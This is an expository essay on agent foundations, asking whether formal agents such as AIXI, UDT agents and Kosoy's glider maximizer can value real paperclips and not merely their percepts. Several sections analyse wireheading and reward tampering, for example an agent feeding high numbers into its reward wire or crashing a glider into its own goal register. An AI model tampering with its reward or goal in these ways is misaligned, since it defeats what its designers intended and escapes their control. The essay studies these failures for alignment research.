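# Whether an agent that values possible worlds can value paperclips

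## The question and the formal ideas behind it

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical agent that does whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It is a common example in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment research that studies idealized agents mathematically. Writers in the field tend to say in prose that the agent wants paperclips, but formally they give it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible world. The agent knows these worlds only as mathematical objects, such as arrangements of particles, grids of cells or strings of bits, and nothing in them is labeled "paperclip". The formal agent therefore wants paperclips in the sense the prose suggests only if some rule picks out the paperclips from the particles or bits in every world the agent might have to consider.

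The ideal agent has, by definition, a complete utility function over every possible physics. Humans don't, so we can't dismiss this problem just because humans want things that have no definition in physics.

### Why paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, need not share human motives. Its sole goal could be "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

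Many arbitrary goals other than making paperclips would have worked as the example. The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The new name reflects a dispute about what the example was meant to show. Many readers thought it was about programmers who foolishly ask for paperclips. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose internal processes settle on some goal that looks random to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips.

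Paperclips are a useful test case because they are physical objects outside the agent, and people can count them without first agreeing on a moral theory. If a formal agent cannot value paperclips, it seems unlikely to be able to value happiness or freedom. How the agent got its goal does not matter for this question.

The goal can also be stated exactly, at least in English. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the agent's utility linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. "Linear" means that doubling the number of paperclip-seconds always doubles the utility.

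### Worlds and expected utility

In this literature, a possible world is one complete way everything could be, from beginning to end, including the agent's own actions and their consequences. A world model is a mathematical object that describes a possible world, usually a program or the output of a program. A simple example is a grid of cells, each on or off, with a rule that determines each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. The starting grid and the rule determine the entire history. The lowest-level terms of the model, here the cells and their states, form its base description. Anything like a paperclip in this world would be a pattern of cells that persists over many steps. To identify it, the agent needs a decoding, which is a rule for finding higher-level things in the base description.

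A utility function over worlds assigns each possible world a number representing how good it is for the agent. Since the agent does not know which world it will end up in, it ranks actions by expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies each world's utility by the probability of that world given the action, then adds up the results. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), where the sum runs over all worlds w.

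Suppose there are only two worlds. The first contains 1,000 paperclips that last 100 seconds each, which makes 100,000 paperclip-seconds. The second contains 10 paperclips that last 2,000 seconds each, which makes 20,000. One action gives each world a probability of 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 60,000. Another action gives the first world a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so its expected utility is only 36,000, and the agent takes the first action.

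The arithmetic is trivial because the two worlds were described in English sentences that already contained the word "paperclip". A world model instead represents each world as a few trillion cell states, and the utility function has to compute the number 100,000 from them.

It may also have to do so again when the physics changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that starts with a classical model of physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers can state that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, and it is no longer obvious how to evaluate any state of the new model. Valuing molecular squiggles instead of paperclips therefore helps less than one might hope. A molecule is closer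 to the base description than a paperclip is, but it can also be absent from a new theory.

### Weighing worlds by the length of their descriptions

The two-world example also started from given probabilities. An ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing must assign a weight to every world that might be real, and in this literature these weights are usually based on description length. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has a short description, because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than the record itself.

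The Solomonoff measure, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives each program of n bits the weight 2^−n, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 13-bit program gets one eighth of that, 1/8,192. Adding 100 bits divides the weight by about 10^30. To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, the usual construction allows no program to be the beginning of another.

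Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. Any assignment of probabilities to infinitely many programs must also eventually give longer programs little weight. No more than 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or higher, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Beyond some length, then, every program must fall below 1/1,000, and the same holds for any other positive threshold. This argument doesn't require the weights to halve with each extra bit, and it allows odd preferences among short programs.

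Program length, and therefore the measure, depends on the programming language. If 20 bits are enough to translate between two languages, switching between them changes a world's description length by at most 20 bits, but that can change its weight by a factor of about a million. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and there is no general method for telling which ones will.

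### A number on a channel, or the world itself

The best-known ideal agent built on this weighting is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls that endpoint theoretically well understood.

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. To choose an action, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions taken. It weights each program by 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, and runs them all forward under each possible course of action. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, assuming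 it will choose later actions in the same way. AIXI learns only by discarding programs whose predictions turn out to be wrong.

The environment programs may contain entire universes, but AIXI uses them only to predict what will arrive on its input channel. If someone wired the reward to a machine that counts paperclips, AIXI would make paperclips for a while, but it would value a device that feeds high numbers into the wire just as much.

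Suppose two programs still fit the agent's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. (A program for a real universe would be longer, but only the ratio of the weights matters here.) Under both, if the agent leaves things as they are, it sees a full warehouse and gets a reward of 1. Under the 10-bit program, there is only a screen in front of the camera and there are no paperclips. Under the 13-bit program, the warehouse is real and holds 900 paperclips. The weights are 8 to 1, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9, and the expected number of paperclips is 100. A second option would produce 200 real paperclips under either program but leave the camera dark and the reward at 0. AIXI declines it because the reward would fall from 1 to 0, but an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world accepts it because the expected number would rise from 100 to 200.

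A more flexible goal does not by itself remove the difference. AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a much wider class of utility functions, defined on the whole history of actions and percepts. These functions can express many goals that a running total of rewards cannot. But while the agent leaves things as they are, the screen and the warehouse produce the same history, so a utility function on histories must assign both worlds the same utility.

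The advantage of goals about percepts, de Blanc points out, is that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent replaces its model of physics, so AIXI avoids the temperature agent's problem. He still finds the approach unsatisfactory because builders of an agent care about changes in its environment, any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

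*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on the agent's learned model of its environment instead. A designer who knows that the environment contains certain kinds of objects writes specifications meant to match those objects in the model, and the utility function depends on the objects' states. Such an agent comes much closer to valuing paperclips, but the designer has to write the specifications before the model exists.

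### Updateless decision theory

AIXI is also not part of the worlds it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare agents like it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think of himself as part of the game. They call such agents dualistic. An agent inside its world has no clean boundary separating it from the rest of that world. It is made of the same stuff as everything else, and the world may contain copies of it or accurate predictions of what it will do.

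Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats the agent as part of the world from the start. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, so the agent's choice of output affects how every program containing that subroutine will run. The designer supplies a list of such programs and a utility function on their complete execution histories. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) formalizes an improved version, in which the agent considers every policy f, a full table of which output to give for each input. For each policy, it estimates the probability M(f, E) that the programs would run as the list of histories E if it followed f, and it picks the policy with the largest Σ M(f, E) · U(E). The agent uses its current input only after choosing a policy, to look up its output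 in the table. An agent that has seen a coin land heads therefore still counts the worlds where it landed tails. This changes the agent's choice in a case Dai models, known as counterfactual mugging, where an agent with $100 meets a reliable predictor and a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays out $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing ends with $100 either way. An agent that ruled out the tails world after seeing heads would compare $0 with $100 and refuse. The UDT agent pays, because its answer to heads also affects what happens in the tails world. If a world's history does not depend on the agent's answer, that world adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

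If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, they reduce to a weight for each program and a utility for each program's history. If the list includes all programs and the weights come from the Solomonoff measure, the value of a policy f is V(f) = Σ 2^−n(p) · U(p, f), where n(p) is the length of program p and U(p, f) is the utility of p's history if the agent follows f. For a paperclip maximizer, U has to count the paperclips in each history. Dai lists how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program as a major open problem. Some writers conjecture that a goal about paperclips translates into preferences over computations, while others answer that paperclips exist only in a map of the world.

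Using this formula to value paperclips raises three difficulties. First, there is the grounding problem: U must identify paperclips in programs whose basic terms do not include them and which nobody has inspected in advance. Second, the sum may have no finite value, because a slightly longer program can describe a world with enormously more paperclips, so that utilities grow faster than the weights shrink. Third, even if the sum is finite, two theories that each describe astronomically many paperclips may favour opposite actions. A minute difference in their weights may then outweigh every ordinary consequence of the choice.

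## The view that preferences over computations can capture paperclips

One answer to the grounding problem is to treat a goal about paperclips as a goal about how certain programs run. If a program describes a world completely, everything that happens in that world, including the bending of every paperclip, happens somewhere in the program's execution history. An agent with the right preferences over execution histories would care about the paperclips and not about its camera image. People who hold this view still have to specify those preferences. They have made the most progress on something much simpler than a paperclip, a pattern of five live cells in a grid world.

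### Preferences over a list of programs

UDT already fits this view because the designer gives the agent a list of programs and a utility function on their execution histories. Suppose the list contains a single program, which describes a workshop and has a variable called "clips" that starts at 0. The program calls the agent's decision algorithm ten times and adds 1 to "clips" whenever the algorithm returns "bend". If utility is the final value of "clips", always bending gives a utility of 10 and never bending gives 0, so the agent bends. Covering its camera with a picture of paperclips would not increase its utility, because the picture would not change "clips".

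The agent affects the workshop because the workshop program runs the agent's algorithm. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai extends this kind of influence to programs that never call the agent's own code. A program might call other code that always returns the same output as the agent, or only the first bit of that output, and the agent's choice then has logical consequences for how that program runs. Usually the agent cannot prove what these consequences are, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which assigns probabilities to the possible execution histories for each output the agent might choose. He leaves open how the subroutine would work.

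The workshop example is easy because the program already contains a variable that counts paperclips. Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging similarly keeps the agent's money in a variable. A program that computes the motion of particles has no variable for paperclips, so the utility function must do the counting.

### The conjecture

In 2012, a defender of UDT on the forum LessWrong conjectured that any goal can be translated into preferences over computations, including maximizing paperclips across a distribution of possible worlds and whatever goals humans turn out to have. According to the conjecture, programmers could then give these preferences to an AI, and people would consider its actions a reasonable way of pursuing the original goal. The conjecture came up in a discussion of how hard it would be to replace AIXI's reward with the agent's estimate of the number of paperclips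 in the world. The defender regarded UDT as a step towards doing so because a UDT agent can care about how a set of computations turns out. The defender called the conjecture a simplification, since it leaves out worlds that no program can compute.

Part of the conjecture is hard to deny. If each computable world contains a definite number of paperclips, then some mathematical function maps each world's execution history to that number, because two histories that agree at every step cannot differ in how many paperclips they contain.

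That result is weak, though, because there are uncountably many functions from histories to numbers, and almost none of them have a finite description. The conjecture is that a programmer could write down the paperclip function, or something close enough to it. The defender did not write down such a function, and the only proposed test for a correct translation is whether people would find the resulting behaviour reasonable.

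Participants in another forum discussion of UDT considered building a module that recognizes paperclips and defining utility as the number it outputs, with a huge penalty for any world in which something has altered the module. They found two problems. First, a UDT utility function has to be a complete mathematical expression, so it cannot contain a term like "what my module perceives" unless the designer has a mathematical model of how agents come to have perceptions. That model would have to settle awkward cases, such as whether an agent should expect to win a lottery if the world makes many copies of its module whenever it wins. Second, the agent could leave the module intact and hold pictures of paperclips in front of it, a problem already known from AIXI.

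### A paperclip as a string of bits

In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (December 2011), Vladimir Slepnev tries to avoid searching execution histories, because he thinks it would be difficult to detect humans, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary physics program. He proposes that the designer choose a bit string that describes the shape of a paperclip and tell the agent to maximize that string's probability under the universal prior. The universal prior applies the Solomonoff weights to finite outputs, so a string's probability is the total weight of all the programs that print it.

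Some programs print the paperclip string, A, because they contain a copy of it, and the agent can't change what those programs print. Other programs compute the history of a universe and then print what is at a particular place in it. For example, 1,024 equally long programs might compute our universe and each read a different place, with only one currently printing A. If the agent rearranges matter so that 512 of them print A, the 1,024 programs together contribute 512 times as much to A's probability as before.

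The agent can raise this probability because the universal prior depends on what every program prints, and some of those programs contain the agent. The prior is a fixed mathematical object, like π, but the agent does not know it completely, and the agent's own choice is among the facts that determine it. The agent therefore influences the prior in the same sense that it influences the workshop program. Slepnev describes the agent as picking from several possible universal priors.

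Slepnev expects that if the agent had an internet connection or some other way to act, it would find our world among the programs and cover it with something that looks like a paperclip from as many viewpoints as possible. He thinks it would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone but, unlike AIXI, probably wouldn't sabotage itself by mining its own processor for silicon.

The proposal can also express goals that cannot be written as a sum of utilities over separate worlds. Slepnev's example is an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples, so it minimizes |P(A) − P(B)|, where B is a string for a staple. Suppose only two programs matter, they have equal weight, and each prints either A or B. The agent wants the two programs to print different strings. Giving each program its own utility cannot capture this preference, because the best output for either program depends on what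 the other prints. The agent needs the most general form of Dai's theory, in which utility is a function of the whole list of histories.

Slepnev calls the idea scary because well-meaning people might use it. They could work out which computational descriptions of a human brain correspond to happiness and have an AI make those descriptions more probable. He thinks this could work, and might even lead to a better outcome than an AI with no regard for humans would, but it would lose many of the other things people value.

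A more basic worry about paperclips is that the probability of A includes every way of printing A. A disk filled with copies of the string therefore serves the agent as well as a pile of steel paperclips, and probably better. A program that reads A from a disk only has to find the disk and copy the bits, whereas a program that reads A from a piece of steel also has to measure the steel and convert its shape into exactly the right string. The agent wants the world to contain easily readable descriptions of a paperclip, which is different from wanting paperclips.

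Even reading the disk is less simple than it sounds. A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that a description of the quantum wave function of the particles in a memory chip looks nothing like the string stored in the chip. The first reply was that a relatively short program converts one into the other. A skeptic strongly doubted this, arguing that in many cases, finding and interpreting the memory might take more data than specifying the universe and the stored string together. The skeptic proposed a test with the Game of Life, a grid world in which people have built working computers out of cells. The test was to run one of these computers for a while in the simulator Golly, then try to extract the contents of its memory with a hex editor, which displays raw data. The defender of the short program then explained that he had been thinking of a universe containing only the chip, and agreed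 that this was not a useful case.

The skeptic may well be right about the lengths, but long extraction programs don't by themselves ruin the proposal. Suppose that reading any memory in our universe takes 5,000 bits instead of 200. The weight of every program that reads such a memory then falls by the same factor of 2^4,800. This doesn't change the agent's preference between two ways of filling memories in our universe, because the factor applies to both. The lengths matter when different ways of reading the same universe are weighed against each other. Under some of the short ones, there may be paperclips where no person would see any.

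### A utility function for gliders

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), by Vanessa Kosoy (writing as Squark), again uses execution histories to construct a utility function that assigns a value to every possible world. Its example is a glider maximizer, an agent that starts out inside the Game of Life and wants gliders.

The puzzle description *Maximum density still life* gives the rules of the Game of Life. Every cell has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that re-forms every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It relates to cells roughly as a paperclip relates to particles. Gliders don't appear in the rules, and no single cell is a glider, but anyone who has the grid can say exactly where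 the gliders are.

Kosoy counts gliders only inside the agent's forward light cone, the region that the agent can influence. The term comes from physics, but the Game of Life has its own speed of light. Gardner (1970) gives it in *The Game of Life, Part I* as the speed of a chess king, one cell per step in any direction. Nothing can spread faster, because a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its immediate neighbours. If the agent's influence begins at a single cell at step 0, it can reach a square of 9 cells by step 1 and (2t + 1)² cells by step t.

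Inside the game, the agent's utility is a discounted count of gliders. For a history h, this comes to

U(h) = Σ β^t · n(h, t),

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards, n(h, t) is the number of gliders inside the light cone at step t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a glider at step 10 is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, for that step. A glider that appears at step 10 and flies on forever adds about 3.49 in total, while one that appears at step 20 adds only 1.22.

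Without a discount, a world with a steady supply of gliders would have infinite utility. The discount has to outweigh the growth of the light cone, and β = 0.9 is enough even if every cell in the light cone counts as a whole glider. This is a large overestimate, since a glider needs five live cells.

| Step t | Cells in the light cone, (2t + 1)² | Discount, 0.9^t | Largest possible contribution |
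|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 441 | 0.349 | 154 |
| 18 | 1,369 | 0.150 | 205 |
| 50 | 10,201 | 0.00515 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 40,401 | 0.0000266 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 160,801 | 0.000000000706 | 0.000113 |

The contributions grow until step 18 and then shrink, because each step multiplies the discount by 0.9 while the number of cells grows by a smaller and smaller percentage. Over all steps, the contributions add up to a ceiling of (1 + 6β + β²)/(1 − β)³, which is 7,210 for β = 0.9 and about 7.9 million for a more patient agent with β = 0.99. The ceiling is finite for every β below 1.

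This agent therefore has a bounded utility function, unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, which values each paperclip-second equally, whenever it occurs and however many others there are. Kosoy assumes bounded utility from the start so that expected values converge. She also uses the continuity of such functions to resolve the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about an agent that forever puts off pressing a button.

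### Extending the function to every world

So far the glider maximizer can evaluate only Game of Life histories. Kosoy wants it to evaluate all possible worlds, so that it looks for the game in whatever universe it inhabits instead of assuming it lives in the game. She represents a possible world as an infinite sequence of bits and weights the sequences by the Solomonoff measure. The utility function must then assign a number to every such sequence x, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with the game.

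She begins by fixing an encoding f, a one-to-one match between histories of the light cone and bit sequences. A simple encoding lists the cells in order and writes 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The first bit gives the single cell at step 0, the next 9 bits the cells at step 1, the next 25 those at step 2, and so on. Any way of filling the light cone with live and dead cells counts as a history, whether or not it obeys the rules of the game, so every bit sequence, even a record of coin flips, decodes into exactly one history.

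Next comes a check of every cell in the decoded history. If the cell's state is the one that the rules prescribe, given its neighbourhood one step earlier, the cell belongs to a set W of rule-obeying cells. (Cells on the edge of the light cone have neighbours outside it, so the check needs some convention for those, such as treating them as dead.) The agent gets credit for gliders in W and pays a penalty for every cell of the light cone outside W. In symbols, this comes to

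U(x) = Σ β^t · [g(t) − γ · b(t)],

where g(t) is the number of gliders made of rule-obeying cells at step t, b(t) is the number of rule-breaking cells at step t, and γ is a positive constant that sets the size of the penalty. Both counts refer to the history that x decodes into.

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, one glider is worth as much as repairing 100 rule-breaking cells at the same step. In a history that obeys the rules everywhere, b(t) is always 0, and the formula gives the same number as the original utility function. In a history decoded from coin flips, each cell has an even chance of being in the state the rules prescribe, so about half of the cells break the rules. The utility is then about −36, ignoring the few gliders that appear by chance. Every history's utility is between −72.1 and 7,210, and the Solomonoff weights add up to at most 1, so the expected utility is finite.

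Kosoy's formula adds the penalty for breaking the rules instead of multiplying by it. One stray flip of a cell at step 10 therefore lowers utility by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, plus the value of any gliders it destroys. This lets the agent strongly prefer a world that follows the rules without expecting to live in one. If a single rule-breaking cell reduced the utility of the whole history to zero, the agent would ignore every world that departs from the game even once, and so act as if such worlds were impossible.

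However, the original goal does not determine γ. No cell ever breaks the rules inside the game, so a preference for gliders there does not specify how bad a rule-breaking cell would be. In an earlier sketch, Kosoy listed other options, including ignoring the rule-breaking cells and penalizing the length of the boundary between regions that follow the rules and regions that don't. All of these agree with the original utility function wherever it applies, but they are different goals, and an agent that had to choose between making gliders and repairing cells could act differently under each. The designer therefore has to decide what the translation adds to the original goal.

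### Gliders on a computer in our universe

A reader of Kosoy's post asked how the set W could pick out cells in a Game of Life running on his computer. Evaluating the utility function seems to require searching a universe of particles for computers, working out what each one is doing and locating the grid in its memory.

Kosoy's answer is that the utility function only decodes a sequence with f, checks the cells and counts the gliders. The search takes place in the sum over programs. Let P be a program that prints a complete description of our universe. If the agent decoded this description directly with f, it would presumably look like noise. But another program runs P, finds the reader's computer in the result, reads the cell values from its memory and prints them in the order that f requires. Its output is a Game of Life history that includes the gliders, and the Solomonoff measure includes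 this program because it covers all programs.

The combined program is longer than P, so it has less weight. If P takes 1,000 bits and the extraction takes another 200, the combined program has weight 2^−1,200, while P alone has weight 2^−1,000. Kosoy expects the extraction program to be fairly short, since the physical universe seems to encode the cell values of such a computer in a natural way. If the memory were scrambled, or if the computer were harder to pick out among the others, the extraction program would be longer and the gliders would count for less.

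Suppose the computer runs the game for 50 steps and contains a single glider from step 10 onwards. The extraction program has to fill in the rest of the light cone, and it can use dead cells, which obey the rules as long as nothing alive comes near them. The glider vanishes when the run ends after step 50, so five cells that should be alive at step 51 are dead. The penalty for them is about 0.0002. The glider contributes a total of 3.44, so the history is worth about 3.44. Multiplying this by the weight 2^−1,200 gives about 10^−361.

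The agent can still act on it. Much shorter programs run the Game of Life directly from a simple starting pattern, and their gliders have far more weight, but the agent can ignore any program whose output doesn't depend on its decision. For an agent in our universe, the remaining programs include P followed by the various extraction programs, which all share the factor 2^−1,000 for the universe. An agent that could start the game on the reader's computer would have a reason to do so. Since no agent can run every program, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) discusses how discovering a theory of physics lets the agent use an approximation.

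The bit sequence x has a different role here from the record of percepts in AIXI. Kosoy explained this to a critic who took x for a sequence of observations and doubted that Solomonoff's method would find descriptions of the world in terms of gliders. The agent needs only that some programs print the relevant part of its universe in the format f, and that its actions affect what those programs print. It does not need to find a single best explanation of what it sees.

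The resulting agent recognizably wants gliders, but it doesn't count them equally. Suppose it can put ten gliders on a computer that takes 200 bits to extract or thirty on one that takes 203 bits, with the same timing in both cases. The three extra bits divide the weight by 8, so the thirty gliders are worth the same as 3.75 gliders on the first computer, and the agent chooses the ten. A person who wanted gliders would presumably choose the thirty. The choice of f also changes the weights by a bounded factor, though the bound may be large.

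The weighting also changes the agent's attitude to time. The discount makes a glider at step 1,000,000 worth 0.9^1,000,000, or about 10^−45,757. But another program runs the same history and starts printing only at step 1,000,000, so the glider appears near the beginning of its output and is hardly discounted. If skipping the earlier steps makes the program 30 bits longer, the glider keeps about a billionth of its value, which is still far more than it has under the original discount. Kosoy concludes that the agent would care a great deal about the distant future even if its utility function gave it little or no importance. She thinks the effective discount falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total.

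This discount oddly favours dates with short descriptions. Skipping exactly 1,000,000 steps takes fewer bits to specify than skipping a patternless seven-digit number of steps, so gliders at step 1,000,000 are worth more. Kosoy does not find this suspicious. She argues that without some penalty for places that are hard to locate, the agent's utility would be dominated by Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and are very numerous in a large enough universe. A commenter agreed that some penalty was necessary but saw no strong argument for this one. He suggested that description length might only limit how much a finite being can care about different parts of the universe, without determining how much it should.

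### From gliders to paperclips

Kosoy extends this idea from gliders to human preferences. She suggests that these refer to an innate model of reality, which people inherit or acquire in early childhood and which describes the world mostly in terms of humans, their emotions and their interactions. A utility function for human preferences would use this model in place of the Game of Life. The agent would then care about anything that a short program can decode into the model's concepts, including both biological humans and whole brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of brains.

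The same method for paperclips would start from a reference model of everyday objects, a simplified world of solid bodies in which bent pieces of wire are easy to count. The utility function would apply to every bit sequence through this model, and summing over programs would identify the paperclips in our universe.

The best argument for this approach is that the designer doesn't have to know the true physics. De Blanc's temperature agent ran into a problem when it replaced its classical model of physics with a quantum one, but an agent of Kosoy's kind can keep its utility function unchanged. The function is defined over all bit sequences from the start and contains the classical model as its reference model. After the discovery of quantum physics, the agent gives more weight to programs that compute a quantum universe and then extract approximate positions of atoms from it. If physicists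 later find something more fundamental than quantum fields, the extraction programs change again while the goal stays the same.

Paperclips are harder to capture than gliders, though. A digital computer can reproduce the Game of Life exactly, so it makes sense to check strictly that cells obey the rules. But no physical object exactly follows a simplified model of solid bodies. Real wire rusts, heats up and wears down, and almost every part of a real workshop would fail a strict check. The designer would need to choose how large a deviation to tolerate and how much to penalize each deviation, in addition to choosing γ, which was already a free choice for gliders.

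The other difference is that a glider is only a pattern. When a computer runs the Game of Life, most people would say that there are gliders on it. If a computer runs a detailed simulation of a paperclip factory, it is much less natural to say that there are paperclips on it. Yet a short program can decode the simulation into the reference model just as it can decode a real factory, and the simulation may well take fewer resources to produce. Kosoy accepts the corresponding result for humans in her treatment of brain emulations, and many people would agree with her. Someone who wants steel paperclips would have to write the difference into the utility function, for instance by requiring that the wire also be made of iron atoms at the lowest level of the world. That would bring back the dependence on a particular physics that the reference model was supposed to remove.

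Kosoy's later formalism, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, represents computations and physics separately. A hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and about computations. To evaluate a course of action, the agent removes the physical states and uses only the remaining belief about computations. This step confused one reader. He wondered what the physical states add if they are removed before the agent evaluates anything, and how they help the agent identify the things its goal is about.

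## The view that paperclips exist only inside a model

In the same 2012 discussion, a skeptic disputed the conjecture that programmers could translate any goal into preferences over computations. The skeptic argued that the physical world contains quarks and leptons but no high-level object called a paperclip. Paperclips appear only in somebody's map, meaning any model or description of the world. If so, an agent that counts paperclips is always counting something in a map.

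The skeptical case in LessWrong comments of that period includes three other claims. The first is that a definition of "paperclip" means nothing until the programmer knows which model the agent will use. The second is that an agent that maximizes a formal definition will find unintended solutions. The third is that useful problem solving does not require values about the real world, so there is little reason to attempt the definition. These claims are mostly independent, and some are stronger than others.

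### Many arrangements, one count

A thousand paperclips can lie in a box in a vast number of ways, and the agent's rule for counting them should return 1,000 for every arrangement. These arrangements are different physical states, and nothing about the particles makes them equivalent. Only the rule groups them together, so the skeptic concludes that the rule is itself a model.

The skeptic describes the rule correctly, but the description doesn't show that the agent cares only about a model. Suppose a world has ten cells, each on or off, and an agent's utility is the number of cells that are on. The world has 1,024 possible states, and exactly five cells are on in 252 of them. The agent is indifferent between those 252 states, although nothing in the cells groups them together. It would be odd to say that this agent cares only about a model of the cells. Any utility function that ignores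 some detail of the world groups states in this way. If such grouping meant that an agent cared only about a model, no agent could care about the mass of a rock either.

The word "map" is used here for both the rule by which an agent assigns a number to each world and the agent's picture, based on its observations, of which world it is in. The rule assigns the same number to two boxes that hold the same number of paperclips in different arrangements, as it should for an agent that wants paperclips. In the earlier example of the screen and the warehouse, the agent's picture is the same in both cases, but the rule assigns 0 to one and 900 to the other.

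The skeptic also asked whether an agent can distinguish two events in the world that leave its map in the same state. The agent can't tell which of them happened, but it can still prefer one to the other as long as its models represent both. For example, the agent that accepted a dark camera to get more paperclips never learned whether it had been looking at a screen.

Another commenter compared making sure that an agent maximizes the real thing, and not a proxy, to disproving solipsism. This seems too demanding, because disproving solipsism would require certainty that the outside world exists, while the agent needs only to give each possibility some weight and a different utility. The worry is justified when none of the agent's models distinguishes the real thing from the proxy. For example, if every model represents nothing beyond the camera lens, none contains a warehouse for the utility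 function to evaluate.

### Definitions and the models they are written for

A programmer who tells an agent to maximize the variable "clips" in the workshop program has defined paperclips only for that program. The definition does not determine what counts as a paperclip in a model made of particles. This is the simplest form of ontological crisis, and it is what the skeptic meant by saying that a definition has meaning only in the context of a model.

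The skeptic thought that defenders of UDT avoided this difficulty by imagining an agent whose internal model is perfect and runs faster than the world. The programmers could then examine the model and see how it represents paperclips. A real agent is a small part of its universe and cannot store an exact copy of the whole. A commenter in another discussion noted a related problem with AIXI. Its hypotheses may use any basic terms, so nobody can give it a utility function about the environment in advance without major changes to its design.

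Kosoy's glider function is a counterexample to the literal claim, since it returns a value whatever physics the agent ends up with. A definition therefore needs only *some* model, such as the Game of Life, which is less than the skeptic requires. A paperclip function built the same way might still count the wrong things, even if it were defined everywhere.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The defender of the conjecture had called it "non-trivial" to replace AIXI's reward with the number of paperclips in the world. When the skeptic complained that people on the forum didn't understand how complicated a definition would be, the defender pointed out that "non-trivial" means "difficult" in technical fields. The skeptic replied that the complaint was about people who treat the definition as a detail, or assume that any AI would come with one.

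They still disagreed about whether UDT helps. Unlike AIXI, UDT has a place for a count of paperclips in the world, but someone still has to supply the count.

### Solutions that nobody intended

If a programmer writes a definition, the skeptic expects the agent to satisfy it in a way that makes no sense to the programmer. The agent might put one paperclip in a box lined with mirrors and announce that there are now infinitely many. Or it might edit its own code so that its test for success always passes. The second is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward or goal instead of achieving anything outside itself.

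Participants argued at length about wireheading, using the example of an agent in the Game of Life. The agent is a program running on a computer made of cells. It has a formal description of the whole grid, including the computer, and searches for a proof that outputting some number N would fill the grid with paperclips. When it finds one, it outputs N and halts. The skeptic objected that an easier solution would be to output a number that sends a glider into the program's own computer, where the collision would change the stored goal so that it counts as achieved.

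The reply was that such a number does not solve the original problem. Suppose that outputting 17 launches the glider, which produces no paperclips but sets a register in the computer to 1,000,000. Outputting 23 starts a factory that makes 500 paperclips, and the register then reads 500. A program that calculates the number of paperclips on the grid gets 0 for the first option and 500 for the second, so it outputs 23. A program that calculates the future contents of the register gets 1,000,000 and 500, so it outputs 17. Both programs are possible, and the designer decides which to build, so storing a goal inside a machine does not automatically lead to wireheading.

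The skeptic was not persuaded, partly because the example gives the program an accurate description of its universe and lets it act only once. A program that has to learn about its world and rewrite itself might behave differently. One participant on the other side acknowledged this gap. The first program could build a successor that senses and modifies itself, but that leaves the whole problem to the first program, and nobody in the discussion knew how the successor should work.

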